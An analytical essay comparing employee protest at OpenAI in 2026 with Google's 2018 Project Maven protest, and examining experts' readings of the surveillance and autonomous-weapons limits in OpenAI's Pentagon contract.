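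## Why OpenAI saw no protest on the scale of Google's in 2018

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and the company gave it up. The protest at OpenAI amounted to ninety-six signatures and one resignation. Much of the difference may be due to size, since Google in 2018 had more than fifteen times as many employees as OpenAI has now.

### The Project Maven protest

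In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. The contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, to win government customers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that Google tried to conceal the deal by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. Gizmodo revealed the deal in March 2018.

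In a letter printed by Global News, employees then told Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reports that more than 3,100 people had signed by 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers. The total later reached roughly 4,000, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

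Google's management defended the contract at first. Greene tried to reassure employees at a companywide meeting, and Google described the work as "non-offensive". A spokesman said most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain, according to an extract in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. That may be true, but hundreds more signed after Google had explained. In May, Fortune (2018) relayed a Gizmodo report that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest.

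On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million job, but The Intercept found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Google was therefore giving up a good deal of future business, but it did not have to break an agreement because it could let the contract expire.

Later that month Google published AI principles with a list of "applications we will not pursue". They ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was much less than the signers had asked for. Google could still work for the military, and it was debatable whether software that analyzes drone footage counts as a weapon. But the principles did lead Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year, according to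 *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an account by a research scientist who left Google's AI laboratory over its military work.

### What became of Google's promises

Google became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people within days, and the organisers later put the total at about 50. The company said the protesters had disrupted colleagues' work, while the organisers said some of those fired had not taken part.

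On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles "haven't changed". Turner pointed out on his last day that this could not be right.

Google's staff objected again in April 2026, when news leaked that the company was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, according to Nolan's (2026) *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The letter later reached around 1,000 signatures.

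Several people left. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a director resigned in June. Turner also left, and in October so did Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer. Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. According to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she began a one-woman strike the day after news of the classified deal, using sick leave and holiday.

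DeepMind's London staff also voted to unionise and asked Google to recognise two unions, Gizmodo reported in *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*. If they succeed, theirs will be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

One effect of the Maven protest outlasted Google's promises. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left the programme in 2018 and they worried it might do something similar again. But the programme continued without Google. Palantir built the Maven system that the military uses today, which now runs OpenAI's models.

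### Dividing by headcount

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Keep refusing mass domestic surveillance and killing without human oversight | Refuse all classified work |
| Signatures | 3,100 to about 4,000 | 96 | About 600 to 1,000 |
| Employees | 70,000 to 85,000 | About 4,500 | About 187,000 |
| Share who signed | 3.6% to 5.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
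| Resignations linked to the work | About 12 | 1 | At least 4 |
| Concession | Let the contract lapse and published AI principles | Added contract language on domestic surveillance | None known on the classified deal |
| Did it last? | Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 | No reported reversal | – |

The 2018 headcount is uncertain. Business Insider put Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 70,000 employees in an article that Pulse Nigeria carried as *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*. Alphabet's results for the first quarter of 2018 gave about 85,000. Estimates of the share who signed therefore range from 3.6% (3,100 of 85,000) to 5.7% (4,000 of 70,000). The share at OpenAI was 2.1% (96 of 4,500).

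Google's Maven letter had 32 to 42 times as many signatures as OpenAI's staff gave to "We Will Not Be Divided". Adjusting for the size of each workforce narrows the gap to between 1.7 and 2.7 times. At Google's 2018 rate, between 164 and 257 OpenAI employees would have signed.

Google's resignation rate was no higher than OpenAI's. A dozen of Google's 70,000 to 85,000 employees resigned, or roughly one in 6,000 or 7,000, whereas Caitlin Kalinowski was one in 4,500 at OpenAI. OpenAI's rate is based on one person and would have doubled if one more had resigned, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's employees were more willing to quit. But the figures also don't support the claim that they were much less willing to resign than Google's.

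Google's staff also had far longer to collect signatures. About a month passed between Gizmodo's report and the count of 3,100, whereas OpenAI's staff had about a day before the company announced its deal.

The two groups of employees differed more in what they asked for than in how many signed, and the difference in demands is harder to explain. Google's employees wanted their company out of the business of war, while OpenAI's asked for two limits that their chief executive said he shared. After OpenAI signed the contract, no known petition asked the company to cancel it.

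### OpenAI's staff could organise when they wanted to

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday morning employees were circulating a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs to all of them. About 500 employees had signed when the letter became public, and soon 738 of about 770 (96%) had. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Altman was back within days.

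That letter was unusually easy to sign. The signers had a job offer from one of the richest companies in the world and were siding with their popular boss. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his firing put the sale in doubt. The letter shows that OpenAI's staff could organise in a weekend, but not that they would do so against management and their own interests.

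The petition of July 2026 is a better test of whether OpenAI's staff were willing to protest. The 394 employees who signed it, calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, were about 8.8% of a workforce of 4,500. Even if OpenAI had grown to 6,000 people by then, they were 6.6%, which is still above the highest estimate for the Maven protest at Google. General timidity therefore can't explain the small protest over the Pentagon, since a much larger one followed four months later over a different issue.

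### Did the staff agree with the work?

The simplest explanation is that most OpenAI employees were content with the Pentagon deal. Albergotti's and CNN's sources said that some employees favoured, or at least accepted, work for the government.

OpenAI's signature count almost stopped growing a day after the deal, perhaps because staff believed that the company had secured the two limits. Google's employees had no such reason to stop protesting in 2018, because their leaders defended Maven and only later offered principles. But OpenAI's count would also have stalled if employees had decided that it was too late.

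No one has polled the staff, so this explanation is untested. An anonymous survey could test it if it asked separately about defensive work, intelligence analysis and targeting. A single question about "military work" would not distinguish people who want to fix security flaws in Army software from people who want to help choose targets.

People who would have objected may also have already left OpenAI or never joined. The company's growth from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026 makes this more plausible. Even if all 770 had stayed, about 83% of the later workforce must have joined after that November, nearly all of them after OpenAI dropped its military ban in January 2024. They chose a company that already allowed some military work, whereas Google's employees in 2018 had joined one that, as The Intercept noted, had previously disavowed it.

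DeepMind's staff had even more reason to feel misled. Turner writes that Google bought the laboratory in 2014 on an explicit promise that its AI would never serve military purposes. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that there had been "a pride in doing AI for good for a very long time". People who joined OpenAI in 2025 had been promised less, so they had less reason to feel betrayed.

Joining after a policy changes is weak evidence of supporting the change. Most people probably don't read the usage policy before they accept a job, and those who did in 2024 or 2025 would have found a ban on weapons. Kalinowski herself joined ten months after the ban on military use ended. Many people left in 2024, but hardly any gave military work as a reason. If the organisers of the 2026 letter anonymously published how long each signer had worked at OpenAI, outsiders could check whether longer-serving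 staff signed more often.

The same sorting may now be happening at Google. A DeepMind employee told the BBC that there "could be a changing of the guard", in which people who had signed up for the original mission leave and newcomers replace them. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report.

### Arguing inside the company

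OpenAI's employees can complain without going public. They argued about Anduril on internal forums and questioned Altman at two all-hands meetings in the week of the classified deal. When they pressed the company in May about its links to the super PAC Leading the Future, it published a statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, told Transformer he was happy that it had. Employees who get an answer may feel less need to sign a protest letter.

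Google's history suggests that internal channels don't reliably keep dissent from growing into protest. In 2018 it had famously open internal discussion, with busy mailing lists and its own social network, yet its protest was larger than OpenAI's. The Maven letter spread inside the company. Google's managers evidently didn't think these channels prevented protest. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards shut down many of the mailing lists and the social network, which made it "harder to organize internally now".

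Turner describes how he used a DeepMind discussion channel to gather support for a petition. In February 2026 he wrote in the channel, which was for current events, that Google should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He understood that Google frowned on organising directly in large channels, so he wrote to those people privately. With help from a few friends, he collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a bad deal.

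OpenAI's employees could have done the same with the Slack channel on Anduril, but as far as is known they didn't. Arguing internally can satisfy employees or help them find allies, probably depending on whether management concedes anything. OpenAI conceded a little in March, when it apologised for the haste and changed the surveillance language, so its internal channels may have calmed some employees. However, no one has asked those who stayed out of the public protest whether they had complained internally first.

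### Money, contracts and fear

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision embarrassed him. The company then dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual.

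These terms may well explain why some people left quietly early in 2024, when the military ban had just ended. They don't explain 2026 well, because OpenAI had withdrawn them nearly two years before, and they applied to departing employees, while the letter needed signatures from people who were staying. Google's contracts don't seem to have been less restrictive either. Liguori told the BBC that "in principle" she may not criticise Google for the rest of her life, but she criticised it anyway.

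Equity could matter even without such a clause. An employee whose savings are mostly in OpenAI shares has a reason not to damage the company, especially when the shares are hard to sell. This would explain how employees acted both in 2023, when signing the letter protected the value of their shares, and in 2026, when a public fight with the Pentagon might have reduced it.

But slower development of advanced AI would probably cost OpenAI's shareholders far more than losing one Pentagon contract, and 394 employees asked for slower development anyway. Wealth can also make people bolder. Seven employees gave an average of about $30,000 to a super PAC opposed to the one OpenAI's president was funding, which doesn't suggest they feared for their finances. Equity may have kept some employees from signing the February letter, but it can't be the main reason so few signed.

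Fear of the government may also have discouraged protest at OpenAI. Its employees had just watched the Pentagon try to cripple Anthropic, whereas Google's employees in 2018 had no reason to expect such retaliation if their company withdrew. Someone who opposed OpenAI's deal could reasonably have decided that breaking it off would be too dangerous, and kept quiet for the company's sake. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration is part of why so many senior people in AI who talk about ethics did nothing, but he is inferring this about people who had disappointed him, and most of them never explained themselves.

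The OpenAI employees who acted showed little sign of fearing the government. Some put their names to the court brief supporting Anthropic, and vice-presidents signed the letter opposing its designation. Employees who feared the government had a safer option in "We Will Not Be Divided", which allowed anonymous signatures, but 98% of staff did not take it. People on work visas have more to fear than citizens, but nobody has reported whether they signed less often. There is no record of an OpenAI employee staying silent for fear of the government, although such a person would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

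### Work that nobody can see

Google employees could easily picture Project Maven's use because they knew that their company's software was analyzing drone footage, and that better analysis could help the military aim its strikes. An agreement covering "all lawful purposes" on a classified network gives employees no such specific use to picture. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune said colleagues were worried about uses that they "cannot see or verify", in the magazine's words. Turner says Google's managers have the same problem, since the government is not going to call Google to tell it that Gemini helped to bomb people. Executives who might have objected will therefore never be warned under such a contract.

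Even unclassified details about OpenAI's work can take a lawsuit to obtain. The Pentagon had asked the company for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines to do what a user asks. Biddle (2026) reported this in September in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act. An employee who would have protested against the Pentagon's request in February may not have known about it.

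Secrecy does not explain the lack of a larger protest in the first week very well, however. Altman announced the 2026 Pentagon agreement on X within hours of reaching it, and for days it was among the biggest news stories in the country, so OpenAI's employees could not have missed it. Google had tried to hide Maven, and its staff protested once they found out. Google's 2026 deal was also less widely known than OpenAI's. Turner heard about it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat on Signal, a messaging app, and the DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues still didn't know about it a week later, which probably held down the number of signatures at Google.

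The invisibility of the work is more likely to matter from now on, because employees need a specific event to protest and will rarely hear of one in classified work unless somebody leaks it. One test would be how OpenAI's employees react if a credible report ever ties their models to a particular strike that killed civilians.

### A different industry

The best evidence that tech workers protest less than they did in 2018 comes from Google. Between 3.6% and 5.7% of its staff signed a letter against analysing drone footage in 2018, but only 0.3% to 0.5% signed one in 2026 against a deal that allows far more. The share who signed fell by at least 85% in eight years. OpenAI's 2.1% was below Google's share in 2018 but above its share in 2026.

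Some of the decline in protest must reflect a change of opinion. Semafor's account that Silicon Valley warmed to defence work after the invasion of Ukraine is believable, and many of Google's current employees joined after it began seeking Pentagon work again. But employees may object as much as ever and no longer expect it to help. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that some colleagues ask, "it's a big company. What do you expect to change?"

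Employees have reasons to be pessimistic. Laura Nolan told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees across the industry, and that companies hope to replace some of their engineers with AI. Google could also have worried in 2018 that it would be alone in an unpopular business, but in 2026 it could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. The one company that refused had been designated a supply-chain risk.

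Turner had concluded by January that petitions, sit-ins and strikes would not move Google, and that even 100 engineers quitting would not. He thought a handful of people who are very hard to replace might, so he put most of his effort into persuading Jeff Dean. Dean signed the court brief for Anthropic but, as far as Turner could tell, never threatened to leave over the deal. (He left Google in the summer, and no public information links his departure to the Pentagon.) If Turner is right, the number of signatures is a poor measure of the pressure on a company, and the 96 names at OpenAI would matter less than whether any of them belonged to someone Altman would find very hard to replace.

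Nobody has established whether employees protested less because their opinions had changed or because they had lost hope that protest would work. The July petition at OpenAI suggests that some still had hope, since 394 people asked for something much harder to get than a better contract. They may have cared more about the dangers of advanced AI than about who uses it in the meantime. OpenAI has long recruited people who worry about those dangers, and an employee can be very frightened of what AI may become in five years but see nothing wrong with the Pentagon using it today.

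## How outside experts read the 2026 Pentagon agreement

OpenAI has published eight sentences, about 260 words, of its contract for the Pentagon's classified networks. It released six on 28 February 2026 and two more on 2 March. Lawyers, privacy groups and former officials studied them for days, and their main complaint was that the contract seemed to forbid much less than OpenAI had announced.

OpenAI announced its three red lines without exceptions, but the February clauses attach a condition to each.

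| Red line, as announced | What the February text forbids | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | "As consistent with" existing surveillance law |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | "Independently" directing them | Only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over "other high-stakes decisions" | Only where the same rules require a person's approval |

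Critics paid little attention to the clause on high-stakes decisions, though it has the same weakness as the others. The published text doesn't mention "social credit" systems, which OpenAI itself gave as an example. If no existing rule requires a person to approve a citizen's score, the clause doesn't stop the Pentagon from automating the scoring.

### Autonomous weapons

What the weapons clause forbids depends mostly on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national-security law, found no act of Congress specifically about autonomous weapons.

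The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets rules for developing and using autonomous weapons but does not ban them. According to the department's summary, designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon must perform reliably under realistic conditions. The directive does not define "appropriate", which the US government has called "a flexible term", saying that what counts as appropriate can vary from one weapon to another. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version and said the new directive would help the United States keep building autonomous weapons.

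OpenAI's clause therefore appears to forbid nothing that the directive allows. For example, if Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to control a ship's missile defence that picks and attacks incoming missiles by itself, the clause doesn't apply. If policy does require that control, running the system without a person was already against the rules. The clause may be narrower still, because it applies only where policy requires human "control", while the directive's standard is human "judgment". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive never triggers the clause.

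The clause could still be of some use, because a breach of the directive, normally the Pentagon's own affair, might also entitle OpenAI to leave the contract. Following existing policy isn't unreasonable either. Even the Astral Codex Ten contributors, who criticised the deal harshly, think some fully autonomous weapons, such as naval missile defences, are clearly appropriate. But OpenAI told the public that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, and the published clause doesn't support a promise that broad.

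The March amendment did not change any of this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that it "does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to", Nolan reported.

### Does the contract fix current law?

If the contract only repeats existing rules, the Pentagon could loosen it by changing those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not affect it. Katrina Mulligan said the company intended "lawful" to mean lawful on the day of signing.

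The published text only partly supports this claim. One sentence, on testing, cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023. The sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, and the permission for "all lawful purposes" is also undated. The expert the Astral Codex Ten contributors consulted doubted that the limits would stay the same if the law changed. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies.

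On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One stated aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, worried that a hasty revision might cut testing short or leave commanders less room for judgment.

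If a new directive dropped one of the 2023 testing requirements, OpenAI would have a decent argument that its contract keeps the old one, because the contract gives the date. But if the new directive let more kinds of weapon operate without human control, the undated clause would seem to forbid less than before, unless a definition that OpenAI hasn't published fixes the meaning of "Department policy".

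### Does cloud-only deployment keep the models out of weapons?

OpenAI argues that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons. This is true of some, such as a drone that has to keep attacking after the enemy jams its radio. A large language model is probably also too slow to steer anything fast, even over a good connection.

But many weapons stay connected to a network. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that an AI in the cloud could steer a drone just as a human pilot does from a distant base. Directive 3000.09 covers armed platforms that people operate remotely, so the Pentagon evidently doesn't think the system controlling a weapon has to be on board.

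Other jobs may matter more than steering. *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That software can run on a server, and a fairly simple missile then only has to reach the coordinates. The military already uses language models for part of this work. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's model for "target identification" in the bombardment of Iran, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

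Human approval of each strike can be a formality. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators spent less than a minute on each suggested target and described themselves as a "stamp of approval". Whether such a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition, and Just Security notes that the term has no settled meaning.

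Cloud-only deployment usefully keeps OpenAI's models off weapons that must work without a connection. But it doesn't prevent the models from choosing targets or controlling a weapon that stays online. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the AI blogger thezvi, Anthropic thought the limit made no difference because its models would always have run in the cloud.

### What "unconstrained monitoring" left open

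Critics wrote more about surveillance than weapons, partly because Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had broken down over it. Emil Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing, according to a New York Times report quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, use Claude on classified material gathered under foreign-intelligence law, but it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data.

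OpenAI's February text contained no such promise, and Transformer found a loophole in every part of the text's ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. Any limit, such as restricting a search to one city, might make the monitoring count as constrained. Data that a company sells on the open market might not count as private. The words "as consistent with these authorities" tie the ban to the same laws that the government relies on when it buys such data.

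In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress that it bought bulk location data from smartphones and did not think it needed a warrant. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required one. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never publicly explained how its purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment after that ruling, and no independent court has reviewed them.

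OpenAI's staff handled questions about bulk commercial data badly. Asked whether the Pentagon could obtain or analyse such data at scale, Mulligan replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) called her answer false and cited a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the practice. Boaz Barak said that the Pentagon had not asked for help with bulk data and that the agreement did not permit it. He couldn't name the clause that ruled it out, but said both sides shared this interpretation. A shared interpretation has some value while the people who hold it stay in their jobs, but contracts exist mainly for when those people leave or disagree. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, later conceded that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reported.

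### One purchase of location data under both texts

Laperruque writes that US Special Operations Command once bought bulk location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one user in a hundred was American, the data covered nearly a million Americans. Suppose the command loaded a file like this into a system running OpenAI's models and made the requests below.

| Request | Text of 28 February | Text of 2 March |
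|---|---|---|
| Follow one named American's phone for a month | Arguably allowed | Forbidden |
| List phones that visited a mosque in Tulsa and later New York | Arguably allowed | Forbidden on an ordinary reading, but a lawyer could dispute it |
| Look for foreign suspects in a file that also contains Americans | Allowed | Probably allowed |

Under the February text, the government would say the purchase was legal and therefore had a lawful purpose. If the work counted as an intelligence activity, the command would also need a foreign-intelligence purpose, and searching for foreign terrorists would qualify. The only other obstacle is the ban on unconstrained monitoring, and a search for one person or one mosque is arguably constrained.

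The March text is much stricter. It forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Following a named American for a month is clearly deliberate tracking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the earlier version named only "private information", which left purchased location, browsing and financial data available.

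The mosque request is harder. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might defend it. The lawyer would say that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the contract cites: intercepting communications, which would not include analysing data the government has bought. The lawyer would add that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply following somebody over time, whereas this is a single search with no particular target.

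Carson's imaginary lawyer is on weak ground in arguing that analysing purchased data could never be surveillance, tracking or monitoring. If that were so, the parties had no reason to mention the "use" of such data, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. The argument about single searches is better because it still gives those words some effect. But a judge might never hear either argument. The Pentagon would apply its own reading first, in secret, and OpenAI would have to notice before it could object.

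The largest remaining gap is that the March text bans only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance of Americans. The government has long described the Americans in its databases as incidental to searches for foreigners. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, but leaked documents showed a few months later that it did so routinely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called this kind of wording "weasel words".

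The contract needs some qualifier like "intentionally", or the Pentagon would break it whenever an American turned up in a file by accident. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, suggested better ones in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. She wrote that the contract could define surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or require special handling whenever such results appear. Without such a change, she warned, "intentionally" might "swallow the prohibition".

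### How much the amendment improved

Bullock welcomed the March language as "a significant improvement" on surveillance. He added that nobody could say anything definite without seeing the whole contract, so whether people felt reassured would probably depend on whether they trusted OpenAI's leaders. He also defended some of the secrecy, saying that a defence contractor may not be free to publish its contract and that Anthropic hadn't published its own.

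Carson at first took a similar view. He wrote that if the Pentagon acted in good faith, the language would be an improvement and would restrict the use of commercial data more than current law does. Within about a week, he told The Intercept that it was "no guardrail at all". He had apparently lost patience with OpenAI's changing explanations. He also co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, but that doesn't easily explain his more favorable first assessment.

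Bullock's judgement seems the better one. The amendment left the Pentagon with a rather strained argument for using the models to search purchased data for particular Americans, where before it had a good one. The new text's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", may still weaken the ban, because they could be read as limiting it rather than merely introducing it. Tillipman thought the structure of the clauses favoured the Pentagon, which interprets those laws.

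OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement. That would exclude some of the agencies most likely to abuse them. But the promise isn't in the two sentences OpenAI published, and Carson doubted it was in the contract, because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Laperruque thought the exclusion was meaningful but asked whether an excluded agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it. The exclusion might not have prevented the prayer-app purchase, because the buyer, Special Operations Command, is not one of the three agencies Mulligan named.

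Bullock was puzzled that the Pentagon accepted this language just after trying to ruin Anthropic for requesting something very similar. He wondered whether it cared more about punishing Anthropic's leaders than about the limits, and the California judge later came to a similar view. Tillipman's explanation was that OpenAI's terms left the government to interpret the limits. If so, the Pentagon gave up less to OpenAI than the two companies' matching red lines suggested.

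### Safeguards beyond the wording

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as contract language. It says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update the classifiers that check how the Pentagon uses its models. Tillipman thought that, on paper, this control might be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because a classifier can stop a forbidden search as it happens, while a lawsuit comes months later.

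She worried that the safety stack might conflict with the contract, because blocking a lawful request could count either as OpenAI exercising its discretion or as OpenAI breaking its promise to allow "all lawful purposes". In a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests he would consider it a broken promise. The March amendment probably helps OpenAI defend a classifier that blocks searches of Americans' purchased data, since the classifier now enforces a contract term and not just a company preference. No published clause gives the same support to a classifier that refuses to help with a lawful autonomous weapon.

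Transformer raised the separate problem that determined users can usually get around a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because an office that planned to break the rules regularly would find it easier to pressure OpenAI into changing a setting than to have its analysts trick the model every day.

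OpenAI also overstated how unusual its safeguards were. Drawing partly on private sources, thezvi reported that Anthropic's model for classified networks already had refusals, classifiers and engineers on hand. He added that outsiders didn't know whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed these arrangements or the Pentagon merely tolerated them. OpenAI may therefore have got a firmer right to its safeguards than Anthropic had.

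OpenAI promised that cleared engineers would help the government use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The expert cited by the Astral Codex Ten contributors was very sceptical that the Pentagon would give them a meaningful role in sensitive work. A contract document dated 27 February, obtained by The Intercept, confirms the promise about engineers and allows the Pentagon to send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The document describes their job as helping staff set up and use the system. They might notice abuse while doing this, but the job as The Intercept describes it doesn't include catching it.

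OpenAI's last resort is to end the contract, which it said it could do if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But a company's right to end a government contract depends on the type of contract, and Tillipman could not tell in March which type OpenAI had signed. The February document appears to update the 2025 prototype contract, which was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible kind that falls outside the usual federal purchasing rules. Such agreements include termination rights and dispute procedures only if the parties wrote them in.

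OpenAI could use even a clear right to leave only after the harm had happened. It would first have to discover the violation on a classified network, then decide to confront a customer that had just tried to cripple Anthropic. The Pentagon might also refuse to let OpenAI withdraw. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

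### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

Through a lawsuit, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and it published two articles about them on 8 September 2026. The more damaging one was *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The Intercept disclosed that it is separately suing OpenAI over copyright.

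A document labelled P00003, an expanded version of the 2025 contract, listed work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models that were "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate page on 6 February, in which OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded version with the same label.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft. He promised a full explanation but then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the Pentagon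 would provide the correct one at some point.

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had rejected the language and "never agreed" to it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase appeared in no "active" contract with OpenAI. Unlike Evans's denial, Bliss's would still be true if the phrase had appeared in an earlier contract that later versions replaced.

There are decent reasons to believe either account. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, nobody had marked this one as a draft, and the government's own lawyer vouched for it. But an agency sorting through hundreds of pages could easily release the wrong file, and the lawyer may have confirmed it without checking. Evans's denial was also specific enough that one signed page could prove him wrong, a risk spokespeople don't usually take. The denial is somewhat more likely to be true. The Pentagon could settle the matter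 by releasing the right document, but nobody appears to have published it since.

The 27 February version has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

It is also unclear how bad the clause would have been. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards". She may be right, and that would contradict OpenAI's statement that it doesn't supply "guardrails off" models. But a model that refuses to discuss explosives can't help a bomb-disposal team, so a military customer could reasonably want fewer such refusals. OpenAI could also train a model that rarely refuses and still use a separate classifier to block forbidden uses.

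Even if OpenAI struck the clause out, the document is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. The request fits Hegseth's memo, and it came only weeks before OpenAI advertised its safety stack as a main defence of its red lines. OpenAI says it resisted this request, but it may have to keep resisting similar ones under this contract.

### What nobody can judge without the full contract

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept in March that OpenAI could do nothing to clarify the deal "except release the contract". He thought it possible that OpenAI knew its red lines were "fake", or that it understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. He had no evidence for either, and the published clauses are also compatible with a third possibility, that unpublished ones fill the gaps. The missing text could answer several questions:

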